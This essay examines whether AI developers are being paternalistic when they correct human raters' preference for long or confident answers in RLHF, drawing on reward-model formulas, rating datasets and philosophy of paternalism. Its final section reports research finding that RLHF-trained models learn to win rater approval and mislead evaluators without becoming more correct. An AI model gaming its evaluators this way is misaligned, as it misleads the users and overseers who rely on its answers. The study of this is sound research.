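# The paternalism objection to correcting human raters' tastes in AI training

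## How raters' choices shape a model, and what counts as paternalism

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People choose between answers that a model has written to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they chose. Developers adopted the method because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

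Raters are the people who compare or score a model's answers. Some are paid, and others are ordinary users who vote. They tend to favour answers that are longer or sound confident, and many developers try to weaken the effect of those tastes on the finished model. The paternalism objection is that these developers are substituting their own judgment for what users want.

### From a choice to a trained model

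The early recipe, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, had three stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives their rough sizes. Developers first trained the model on about 10,000 example answers, so that it replied to questions instead of continuing the text. They then collected about 100,000 comparisons from raters and trained a second model on them. Finally, they used about 100,000 more prompts to train the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

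In a comparison, a rater sees one prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. The form often has a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly keep only which answer won. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the book's online version, that the winner need not be correct. It only has to beat the other answer, and sometimes both are wrong.

The second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, written r. Developers fit it so that the numbers predict the raters' choices through this formula:

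P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model and also use it to rank sports teams from game results. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them, and a reward of 3 is meaningless without another score to compare it with.

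The formula gives a probability because raters are inconsistent, both with one another and with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences.

The fitting procedure adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty across all comparisons, where the penalty for each comparison is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the chosen answer scores 0.4 above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.51. If it scores 0.4 below, the penalty is about 0.91, and the procedure pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down. Over many thousands of comparisons, whatever features the winning answers share come to raise the score, whether or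 not any rater had them in mind.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The number β sets how strongly the penalty restrains the model. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards odd answers that score well but that no rater would like, because the reward is only a proxy for what people think.

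Training has become more complicated since InstructGPT, and developers now run many rounds of it. Some use algorithms that learn directly from the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Some replace part of the human feedback with judgments by other AI models, though Lambert says the proportions are unknown for the latest systems. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward. Raters matter most where no such check exists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a large public set of ratings from the chip company NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can verify.

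### What a taste looks like in the data

A taste is a liking for some feature of an answer, apart from whether the answer is correct. A single choice cannot reveal a taste. Suppose a rater prefers "The treaty dates from 1648" to "I believe the treaty dates from 1648, though I am not certain." The rater could have many reasons for that choice. But if raters consistently choose the more confident answer across thousands of pairs, their ratings reflect a taste for confidence, and the reward model will learn it.

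Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website (now called Arena) where visitors compare two models' answers, tended to prefer wordier and more confident answers. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model mark which answer in each pair was wordier, more confident and so on, using 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. They then measured how well those marks agreed with the votes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.16 for wordier answers and 0.10 for more confident ones. It was −0.05 for answers that admitted more uncertainty or more limits, so voters leaned slightly against them.

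If every pair contained one clearly wordier answer, 0.16 would mean that voters chose it 58% of the time. Under the same assumption, 0.10 for confidence would mean that they chose the more confident answer 55% of the time. These tastes are mild, about as strong as the voters' preference for more factually correct answers (0.11, again as marked by the AI model). Findeis and colleagues note that they measured correlation, so voters may not have meant to reward length.

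Length stands out more sharply in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored up to four answers to the same prompt on a scale of 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these answers, scored by 1,396 raters. They compared answers within each conversation and controlled for which model had written them. Of the twelve features they measured, length was the most strongly associated with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, so most of the difference in ratings came from other factors. Raters also saw longer answers as more factual and informative.

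Not all raters prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues searched the raters' written comments and found requests for shorter answers from 7% of raters and for longer answers from 24%. Their search missed many indirect requests, so both figures are probably low. Raters who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they scored other conversations.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found the same pattern in a specialised subject. In its comparisons of medical answers, the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones.

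### Where developers can correct a taste

A correction is any step developers take that gives a taste in the ratings less influence on the model than it would otherwise have. They can take such a step when they recruit and instruct raters, build the reward model, or evaluate the finished model.

Most of the ratings behind popular models come from paid workforces, whose instructions Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases. In the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published, for example, raters score each of two answers for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness before saying which they prefer. A high wordiness score means only that the answer is long, while repetition and irrelevant material lower the clarity score. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not consult an AI model. They can still prefer the longer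 answer, but they have to think about length and correctness separately before choosing.

Developers shape ratings by choosing which raters and judgments to use, as well as by instructing raters. Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming questions. They collected three to five judgments of each pair of responses, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three still differed widely. This filter removes careless judgments, but it can also remove judgments that reflect unusual tastes.

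In another dataset, MultiPref, Findeis and colleagues found that experts also preferred wordier answers, but less strongly than non-experts did. The preference measured 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgments, and 0.37 in both sets from non-experts. An AI model doing the same job showed it at 0.38, so replacing people with that model would not have reduced it.

Researchers can also let raters follow their own opinions. To learn how much people's preferences differ, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and asked them to choose the answer they preferred out of four. Ratings gathered that way and ratings gathered under NVIDIA's guidelines are both called human preferences, though they record rather different things.

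Developers can keep the ratings as they are and change what the reward model learns from them, for instance by estimating how much of each win is due to length and excluding that from the score. Lambert judges that wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce in training than flattery. One reason is surely that a computer can count words and headings. Confidence is harder to correct for, since a person or a model must first judge how confident an answer sounds. Findeis and colleagues used an AI model for this. A developer correcting for confidence would need a similar judge, and the judge's mistakes would affect the correction.

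**Evaluation.** Developers compare versions of a model before they release one, and public leaderboards compare models from different companies. A comparison that rewards length favours long-winded models even when their training did not. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard while releasing a different version to the public. Findeis and colleagues compared the two and found the Arena version wordier in nearly every pair of answers. By then, Chatbot Arena's operators had added a correction called style control to their rankings, which moved several well-known models up or down.

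### A length term, with numbers

Style control is also the simplest correction to write out. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, start from the Bradley-Terry formula and add terms for the length of the answer and for its headings, bold text and lists. Length turned out to matter most. With length alone, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid[(q_A − q_B) + w × (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)]

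Here q is the part of an answer's score that the length term doesn't cover, which can loosely be called quality. The weight w measures how strongly raters favor length. Dividing by the sum of the two lengths makes the difference relative to how long the answers are. Twenty extra tokens (the word fragments that language models process) hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the fraction is about 0.02, but between answers of 20 and 40 tokens the fraction is 0.33.

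Li and colleagues use the formula to rank models, so they give each model one q for all its answers. A developer can put the same term into a reward model, where each answer has its own q.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer A has 500 tokens and answer B has 300, so the length difference is 200/800 = 0.25. A is slightly better, with a quality gap of 0.2, and the length weight w is 0.8. The length term adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which brings the total to 0.4, so A wins with probability sigmoid(0.4), about 60%. To correct for length, the developer estimates w from all the comparisons together, then drops the length term and keeps only the quality scores. A now wins with probability sigmoid(0.2), about 55%.

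A correction of only five percentage points can change which answer comes out ahead. If A were slightly worse than B, with a quality gap of −0.1 and all else equal, raters would still choose A 52% of the time because of its length. Removing the length term would lower A's share to 48%.

Training then magnifies the gap, because the algorithm pushes the language model towards whichever answer scores higher and only the distance penalty limits the shift. Suppose the model can give only these two answers, starts by giving each half the time, and is trained with a β of 0.1 (again an invented figure). At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of A over B are e^(score gap/β). With the length term, the gap is 0.1 and the trained model gives the longer, slightly worse answer 73% of the time, compared with 27% without the term. The trained model would reproduce the raters' own split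 of 52 to 48 only if β were 1. When β is small, a mild taste among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, and a modest correction can have a large effect.

The calculation assumes that the formula correctly separates length from quality, which it may not. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. Some answers are long because they explain the reasoning step by step, which also makes them better. If the data contain many such answers, w will include part of their merit, and dropping the length term will discard it.

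### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who has written on the subject since the 1970s, offers a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing or omitting something when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does it without Y's consent.
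3. X does it only because X believes it will make Y better off, or will in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin thinks interference is the hardest of these conditions to define. Lies, threats of force, and withholding information that a person has a right to are clear cases. But he also imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with. It is similarly unclear whether nudges count as interference, since they steer people by the way a choice is presented but leave every option open.

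Acting without someone's consent is different from acting against their wishes, because the person may not know that anything is happening. For example, a user who has never heard of reward models has neither agreed to a correction nor refused one.

The word "only" in Dworkin's definition excludes acts with mixed motives, and Dworkin himself wonders whether it is too strong. People often have several reasons at once, and a legislature may pass a law for the citizens' own good when concern for third parties would have been reason enough. Under this definition, a company that shortened its model's answers purely to save on computing would not be acting paternalistically, no matter how much its users disliked the change.

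Dworkin separates pure paternalism, where the people interfered with are the people protected, from impure paternalism, where the interference reaches others as well. A ban on making cigarettes is impure because it restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Correcting a paid rater's taste somewhat resembles this, because the rater whose choice is given less weight is usually not the person who will read the answers. When users vote on answers, the voter and the reader can be the same person. Because AI developers are companies, they can be called paternalistic only in what Dworkin calls the broad sense of the word, which covers institutions and individuals. The narrow sense covers only coercion by the state.

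Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, paternalism is justified, so calling an act paternalistic does not settle whether it is wrong. Two of the distinctions Dworkin draws among their views are directly relevant to raters and their tastes.

One distinction is between soft and hard paternalism. His example comes from John Stuart Mill: a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would use force only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die, the soft paternalist must let him go, because soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice may not be informed and voluntary. A hard paternalist holds that it may sometimes be right to stop him anyway.

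The other distinction, between weak and strong paternalism, concerns the kind of mistake one may correct. A weak paternalist will interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their ends. For example, he may make a driver wear a seat belt if the driver cares more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist thinks that ends can be mistaken too, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she truly prefers the wind in her hair to being safe. Dworkin adds that a weak paternalist may hold back a man who is about to jump from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but not one who is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

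The same choice between two answers can fall on either side of that line, and the data don't show which. A rater who wants the correct answer but picks the longer one because length looks like a sign of care may have made a mistake about means. Another rater picks the longer answer because she enjoys reading at length. Her taste is an end, and only a strong paternalist would claim a right to correct it for her own good.

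## The case that correcting raters imposes developers' judgment on users

A developer who trims a model's long answers may sincerely believe that users will be better off. Critics can accept that and still object, because they think the choice belongs to the users. Their case has four premises:

1. Raters' choices are the best evidence anyone has of what users want from a model's answers.
2. A liking for detail or for a confident tone concerns a person's own reading. It is not a mistake about the facts.
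3. Overriding that liking for people's own good, without their consent, is paternalism.
4. There is a presumption against treating adults paternalistically, so anyone who does it owes them a justification.

The conclusion is that developers who correct raters' tastes for users' own good impose their own judgment on those users, which is wrong unless they can justify it.

Each premise has supporters, but few of them argue for the conclusion. Some of the most useful support for the premises comes from researchers who propose corrections themselves.

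The conclusion applies only to corrections that developers make for the user's sake, because only those are paternalistic on Dworkin's definition. The presumption can also be overridden, so someone who accepts all four premises can still favour a particular correction if the developers have a good enough reason.

### Votes as evidence of what users want

RLHF is built on the premise that raters' choices show what users want. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods assume a true reward function, which raters' choices reflect apart from some noise. Random noise cancels out over thousands of comparisons, but a taste pushes choices the same way each time, so the method counts it as part of what people want. A developer who removes that taste is abandoning the assumption that justified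 collecting the ratings.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises standard training for treating the user as all-knowing, when the user may be a learner with false beliefs. It focuses mainly on people who favour answers that confirm what they already think. That problem concerns belief more than length or tone, but the same doubt applies to those preferences, because people can make the same mistake consistently.

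*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, by the economist El Hadi Caoui (2025), shows how much one can learn by taking votes at face value. Caoui treated Chatbot Arena as a market in which people choose between products. The data included about 242,000 comparisons from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, of which Caoui analysed the English ones. Visitors to the site see two anonymous answers to their own question, from models picked at random, so neither brand nor price affects the vote. Caoui argues that human evaluation is the only reliable standard of helpfulness for open-ended questions.

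In the model, each answer has a utility u, a number for how much the voter values it, and the chance that answer A wins is

P(A wins) = e^(u_A) / (1 + e^(u_A) + e^(u_B))

The 1 stands for the voter's option of rejecting both answers as bad. Without it, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. An answer's utility is a weighted sum of its visible features (length, lists, reading difficulty, tone) and the capabilities of the model that wrote it, measured mostly by benchmark scores, plus any quality these leave out. The weights vary by voter and question, so a table can help an answer about travel but not a poem. An AI model labelled each answer's tone as assertive ("You should do X"), tentative ("This might help") or neutral.

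Voters disliked tentative answers on every kind of question. A tentative tone lowered utility by 0.215 compared with a neutral one. If two answers differed only in that respect, the tentative one would get about 45% of the votes that picked a winner. Voters also slightly disliked an assertive tone (−0.044), so their apparent preference for confidence may come mostly from a dislike of hedging.

Some tentative answers may have lost because they were less useful. Caoui's analysis accounts for each AI model's general capability, but not for whether a particular answer was correct. Caoui acknowledges that length raises the same problem. Voters valued length on every topic, but longer answers also tend to be more complete, and the estimate doesn't separate length from completeness.

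Caoui then used the weights to estimate consumer surplus, which normally means the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the surplus per user rose by 38% if people choose the best model for each question, and by 54% if they stick with one company. Based on a survey estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month from language models in 2024, those gains are worth $37.40 and $52.90 a month.

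To find out how much of this came from style, Caoui recalculated the 2025 figure as if every 2025 model wrote in the average style of 2024. When people chose a model for each question, 61% of the gain remained, which Caoui attributes to model intelligence. The other 39% came from features such as tone, readability, formatting and length. For practical guidance, style accounted for 44% of the gain, or 47% if people stuck with one company. For coding, the figures were 29% and 32%.

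Taken at face value, these numbers support the critics of corrections. They imply that the changes in style were worth roughly $15 to $22 a month to each user, and that users would have lost that value if developers had frozen their models' style in 2024.

But this surplus is votes converted into money, so anything voters favour counts as a benefit, including an answer that won because it sounded surer than it should have. People who defend corrections deny that votes measure benefit in such cases, so the estimate can't settle the argument with them. It does show that voters care a good deal about style. Caoui, who doesn't discuss corrections, describes the votes as revealed preferences (inferred from what people choose) and warns that they may not match a model's capabilities.

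### Style as something worth wanting

Lambert thinks developers would be wrong to dismiss these tastes as superficial. RLHF had an early reputation for being "just style transfer", and he answers that style is a large part of what makes writing valuable. A new book can retell known material and become a bestseller, as *Sapiens* did, because the way information is presented affects what readers get from it. He also cites Meta's Llama 3 models, which did very well on Chatbot Arena. People generally attribute this to their personality, which was more succinct and clever than that of other models at the time. If RLHF only makes models more fun, he writes, "that is delivered value". He had already made this argument in spring 2024 in *How RLHF works, part 2*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter.

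Lambert also prints a model's answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from before and after it was trained on preferences. The earlier answer was four plain paragraphs. The later one gave similar information in numbered and bulleted lists, with separate headings for applications and challenges. It was also longer, even though the developers had used a training method designed to control length. A reader could reasonably prefer either answer, and someone who prefers the list doesn't seem to be getting any fact wrong.

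Caoui's estimates fit the idea that formatting, readability and tone are matters of taste. Voters differed more in how much they valued these qualities than in how much they valued a model's capabilities, which depended more on the question than on the person asking it. For example, nearly everyone who asks for code wants it to work, but people disagree about whether answers should use bullet points.

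Those disagreements are a problem for the critics too. If each taste follows a bell curve across voters, as Caoui assumes, the estimates imply that on a typical question about a fifth of voters prefer a tentative tone to a neutral one, and about a quarter prefer shorter answers. Lambert likewise points out that training matches the average preference of many raters, which isn't the preference of every user. A model trained on uncorrected ratings therefore also imposes a taste on people, that of the majority. Critics can reply that a majority of raters has a better claim to decide than a handful of developers, but that argument is about who should decide for others and no longer rests on leaving each person to choose.

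Lambert himself approves of some corrections, such as the length corrections in two automatic evaluations, AlpacaEval and WildBench, because they let models that give shorter, useful answers win. He also describes models that developers had pushed so far towards chattiness (long answers full of lists, bold text and emojis) that they became worse at other things. The developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, for instance, found that training on preferences improved human evaluations but lowered benchmark scores.

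AI models do the judging in those evaluations, and the paternalism objection applies only where the taste being corrected belongs to people. Much of the open training data of the time also came from AI judges. According to Interconnects, GPT-4 picked the winners in most of the popular datasets in 2024, and it was known to favour long answers and answers written like its own. A developer who corrects for length in such data is overriding GPT-4's preference.

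The objection is also weaker for confidence than for length. Someone who prefers long answers may simply like length, but a confident tone also signals how far to trust an answer. If raters choose confident answers because they take the tone as a sign of accuracy, their preference involves a belief that may be false, and evidence on whether the tone misleads them bears directly on the second premise.

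### Whether a correction is paternalism, and who must justify it

Two of Dworkin's three conditions for paternalism are easy to meet when developers correct raters' tastes. Users rarely consent to the correction, and developers often make it for users' benefit. The third condition, that the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is harder to meet because users remain free to ask for whatever they like.

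Users' freedom to choose a model's style depends on how much they can change by asking. Caoui notes that users' instructions and settings work only within limits that companies fix during training, so users cannot fully restore a style that training has removed. They can complain or switch to another company's model. After OpenAI released GPT-5, so many users preferred the style of the older GPT-4o that the company brought it back, although GPT-5 was more capable. Switching helps only while some company offers the style a user wants, which may stop being true if every developer makes the same correction.

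*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reports that the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch define autonomy as a person's control over their own evaluations and choices. Rational persuasion respects that control, while steering people by exploiting flaws in their decision-making diminishes it. Asking raters in the guidelines to consider whether a long answer repeats itself gives them a reason and leaves the verdict to them. Subtracting the effect of length afterwards is more objectionable by this test, because it changes what their verdict does without telling them anything.

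Researchers who work on corrections acknowledge the problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a language model to detect biases in human feedback, so that the reward model can allow for them. In the ethics section, the researchers ask what it could mean to recover a person's true preference "when that preference is not the one we express or choose", and concede that letting a language model decide what is true despite explicit feedback risks paternalism. *Position* (2026) calls for training models to promote users' well-being, but notes that this may embed contested values. It proposes letting users choose and override how the model treats them, though it notes that opting in does not remove all paternalism.

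*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) applies liberal philosophy's presumption against paternalism to AI products. On its account, paternalism is unjustified when one party replaces another person's options with those it considers best for them, without meeting the burden of justification. Such cases can arise when someone designs an AI product to help people without understanding the goals and values that make up their idea of a good life, a description that closely fits a company serving millions of strangers.

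The burden of justifying interference presumably depends on what is at stake. *Beneficent Intelligence* distinguishes choices about basic matters, such as one's health or control of one's body, from choices about how to pursue one's own plans. Few people's plans depend on the length of a chatbot's answers, so a modest reason may be enough to shorten them. Critics can point out that the same small interference affects a very large number of people.

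A more radical response is that developers cannot avoid paternalism, so a presumption against it makes no sense. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's *Nudge* defends this view with the example of a cafeteria. Customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the director has to put something at the front. She cannot give customers what they would have chosen on their own, because what they choose depends on her arrangement. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should arrange the food to make her customers best off.

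Developers' training settings determine how far a mild taste is magnified, so developers shape the result even when they don't correct the ratings. But the critics' argument still holds, because developers can try to stay close to what people chose, for instance by preventing training from exaggerating mild tastes. A correction that only undoes the exaggeration would be much easier to defend than one that makes responses shorter than raters wanted.

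### Can a correction recover what raters really want?

The most ambitious defence is that correcting raters overrides nobody. Perhaps the raters were in a hurry and never wanted the longer answer, and the correction gives them what they would have chosen if they had thought clearly. Economists use the term "preference purification" for working out what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treating that as their true preference. Sunstein and Thaler rely on it when they promise to make people better off as judged by themselves. They count a decision as an error if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

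Infante and colleagues argue that such true preferences may not exist. They start from experiments in which a seemingly irrelevant detail changes people's choices. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

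An economist who wants to purify these preferences has to say what the students would have chosen if they had reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues think this means imagining a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of human psychology that distorts its wishes. They find no psychological basis for such an agent. Rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do, and the economists who purify preferences don't give one. The distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking doesn't provide one either. Reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to assist when automatic thinking runs into difficulty, so there is little reason to expect it to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

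They then assume perfect reasoning for the sake of argument. Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything about how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he can follow his inclination and take whichever is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning. So Joe's choice need not be a mistake just because it depends on the display, and he may have no hidden preference to find.

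Critics have targeted a statistical method proposed by the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, who imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. She fits a model to the answers that includes terms for known biases, such as giving too much weight to losses. She then sets those terms to the values a perfectly rational person would have, and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

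Infante and colleagues object that the bias terms show only that the patient chose as if he had false beliefs about the probabilities, not that he actually had them. People who make such choices in experiments have usually just heard the probabilities and would repeat them correctly if asked.

Infante and colleagues don't discuss AI, but the doctor's method closely resembles dropping the length term from a reward model. The weight on length shows that raters chose as if length were worth something to them, not that they mistook length for quality or that the remaining "debiased" rating is anyone's actual view. If two answers are equally accurate and useful, a rater who takes the longer one because she likes long answers has made no error for the developer to correct.

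Infante and colleagues would accept the same calculation if it were described more modestly. A professional may need to tidy up inconsistent data to fit her model, which they call regularisation, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the client really prefers. A developer could similarly say that the company favours concise answers and has adjusted the ratings accordingly. That would be honest, but it would concede the critics' main point that the judgment is the company's.

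The argument allows some corrections. Infante and colleagues make an exception for people who buy energy on one tariff when another offers the identical product for less. It is reasonable to call this a mistake because prices rank the options regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Factual accuracy ranks rated answers in the same way, but length does not. Confidence does so only partly. Nothing outside the reader ranks a firm tone above a gentle one, but developers can check how often answers that sound certain are right.

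In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) replied to the critique, which had named him as an ally of the economists. He denies that purifying preferences requires an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can infer from these ordinary facts that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and therefore that he would choose fruit if he were thinking clearly. Hausman also suggests experiments that present the options without bias. He treats preferences as useful evidence of a person's well-being, not as what constitutes it, so they can be informative without being perfect.

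Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that the example assumes what it needs to prove. Joe regrets the cake in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought only enough money for fruit. He cares about health and small pleasures in both places but weighs them differently. Asking him which setting reflects his true self wouldn't help, because his answer could also depend on the setting. They also doubt that anyone can identify an unbiased experiment. People sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher price on the option they rejected, and neither procedure is obviously the faulty one. AI researchers face a version of this problem, since people choose between answers in Chatbot Arena but score each answer in PRISM.

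Later work on purification tries to do without the inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which requires only that a person's attitudes be consistent, however she came to hold them. Her purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were changed as little as possible to make them consistent. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes this means choosing fruit, knows the choice is hers, and intends to eat cake. Her attitudes conflict, and changing her choice to fruit would resolve the conflict.

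This gets rid of the dubious psychology, but there is often more than one way to become consistent. The woman could also give up her intention to stay healthy. To choose between the two, defenders bring in further evidence about what is good for people, for example that health usually is.

Purification works best for ratings when developers know what the raters were trying to do. If a rater wants the correct answer, believes that the shorter one is correct and picks the longer one anyway, the rater has made a mistake and the fix is fairly clear. Most comparisons record only the pick, and nothing else in that data conflicts with a liking for length. A developer who wants to call that liking an error must therefore supply the rater's aim, or a view about what is good for the rater. This makes purification a reasonable defence of correcting mistakes that raters would recognise as mistakes, but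 a weak defence of corrections based only on a developer's belief that people should read less.

### Inconvenient feedback and developers' interests

Conitzer and colleagues, including Lambert, raise the same worry about AI training. They observe that correcting for a psychological effect seems to require a model in which the effect hides people's "true" values, and ask whether those values correspond to anything real. They also ask whether a correction might discard valuable information, and whether someone could abuse the power to make corrections to get rid of inconvenient feedback. They leave these questions open.

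Correcting raters can discard useful information. People asked to help decide how to allocate kidneys can become indecisive because the question has moral implications. A developer who treated their hesitation as noise would delete a sign that they found the decision hard.

Developers would need a motive to abuse correction deliberately, and on length and tone, the commercial motives that Caoui and Lambert describe are mostly reasons to indulge raters' tastes. Caoui reports that companies cite their Arena rankings in announcements and marketing, and infers that they watch those rankings and respond to them. Lambert describes developers making their models ever chattier to score high on chat leaderboards. *Position* adds that companies already optimise for how much people use a product and whether they come back.

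The answers have changed in a way that fits these incentives. In Caoui's data, the average answer grew from 563 tokens in the summer of 2024 to 995 in the spring and summer of 2025. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%, and the share with a tentative tone fell from 16% to 14%. Anthropic's models, however, wrote consistently shorter answers than Google's or xAI's.

This evidence makes it less likely that companies correct for length and tone out of self-interest, since a correction may lose them votes. It also makes leaving ratings uncorrected look less like deference to users. A company that follows raters' tastes to improve its ranking would have reason to do so even if the longer answers didn't help users.

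## The reply that raters cannot check the answers they judge

Critics of corrections hold that a preference for long or confident answers is only a matter of taste in reading and involves no factual mistake, but this is doubtful for many ratings. A rater who cannot tell which of two answers is correct still has to pick one, and length and a confident tone are easy to notice. If she treats them as signs of correctness and they are unreliable, she will sometimes pick the wrong answer when she meant to pick the correct one.

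Someone who judges answers to a factual question usually wants the correct one, but she lacks the knowledge or time to check, so she relies on features such as length and confidence. Training then rewards those features, and the model gets better at looking right without necessarily being right more often. On this reply, a developer who gives those features less weight in such a case is helping the rater get what she already wants.

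Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. R* is the reward for what developers actually want, such as correct answers, which experts can usually identify when they have no time limit. R_human is the verdict of one rater in a hurry. R_train is the score given during training by a reward model or another automatic substitute for raters. Training raises R_train, which inherits the weaknesses of R_human. If an answer can win approval without being correct, R_train and R_human can both rise while R* stays the same.

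Another part of the reply is that raters, too, want R* on factual questions. Wen and colleagues treat a mistaken approval as a faulty measurement to fix, and they don't discuss paternalism.

### Weak paternalism, or none

Whether correcting for raters' errors counts as paternalism depends on whose choice the developer discounts. A developer that pays a rater to find correct answers and then allows for her errors is checking her work. This doesn't restrict her liberty, and it isn't done for her good. Any complaint would have to come from users, but a user who asks when a treaty was signed wants the date. Giving him the right date more often interferes with nothing he cares about, so by Dworkin's definition the developer is not being paternalistic toward either the rater or the user.

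A user who votes on answers to his own question has a better complaint. He has chosen an answer, and the developer acts against that choice for the user's benefit without asking him. This is weak paternalism, because the developer corrects only the means to the user's end. A soft paternalist could also accept it, since a choice based on a false belief about which answer is correct is not informed.

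Both verdicts assume that the person was trying to pick the correct answer. This was true by design in some experiments, but in others people could choose on any grounds.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In an early experiment on tone, reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked the answers for specific kinds of error. Another gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Across 900 answers, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, far more than factual errors did.

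The researchers then varied the tone of 1,500 new answers. They used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it well. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The assertive answers contained more factual errors than the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported fewer. The researchers found factual errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers and 12.5% of the cautious ones, while crowdworkers found them in 2.2% and 7.1%.

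The cautious answers had fewer real errors partly because they tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers also concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers missed so many more errors in the assertive answers that neither point is likely to account for the result.

These crowdworkers could have checked more than they did. Their instructions were to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay came to over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on a pair. Often, raters cannot check an answer only because the job does not allow enough time.

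The overall scores are harder to interpret. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, but these raters were only asked how happy they would be with each answer, so they may have mistaken assertiveness for accuracy or simply liked it. Also, not every feature of style is misleading. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language (18.6%) than in simple language (25.0%), though crowdworkers didn't notice the difference.

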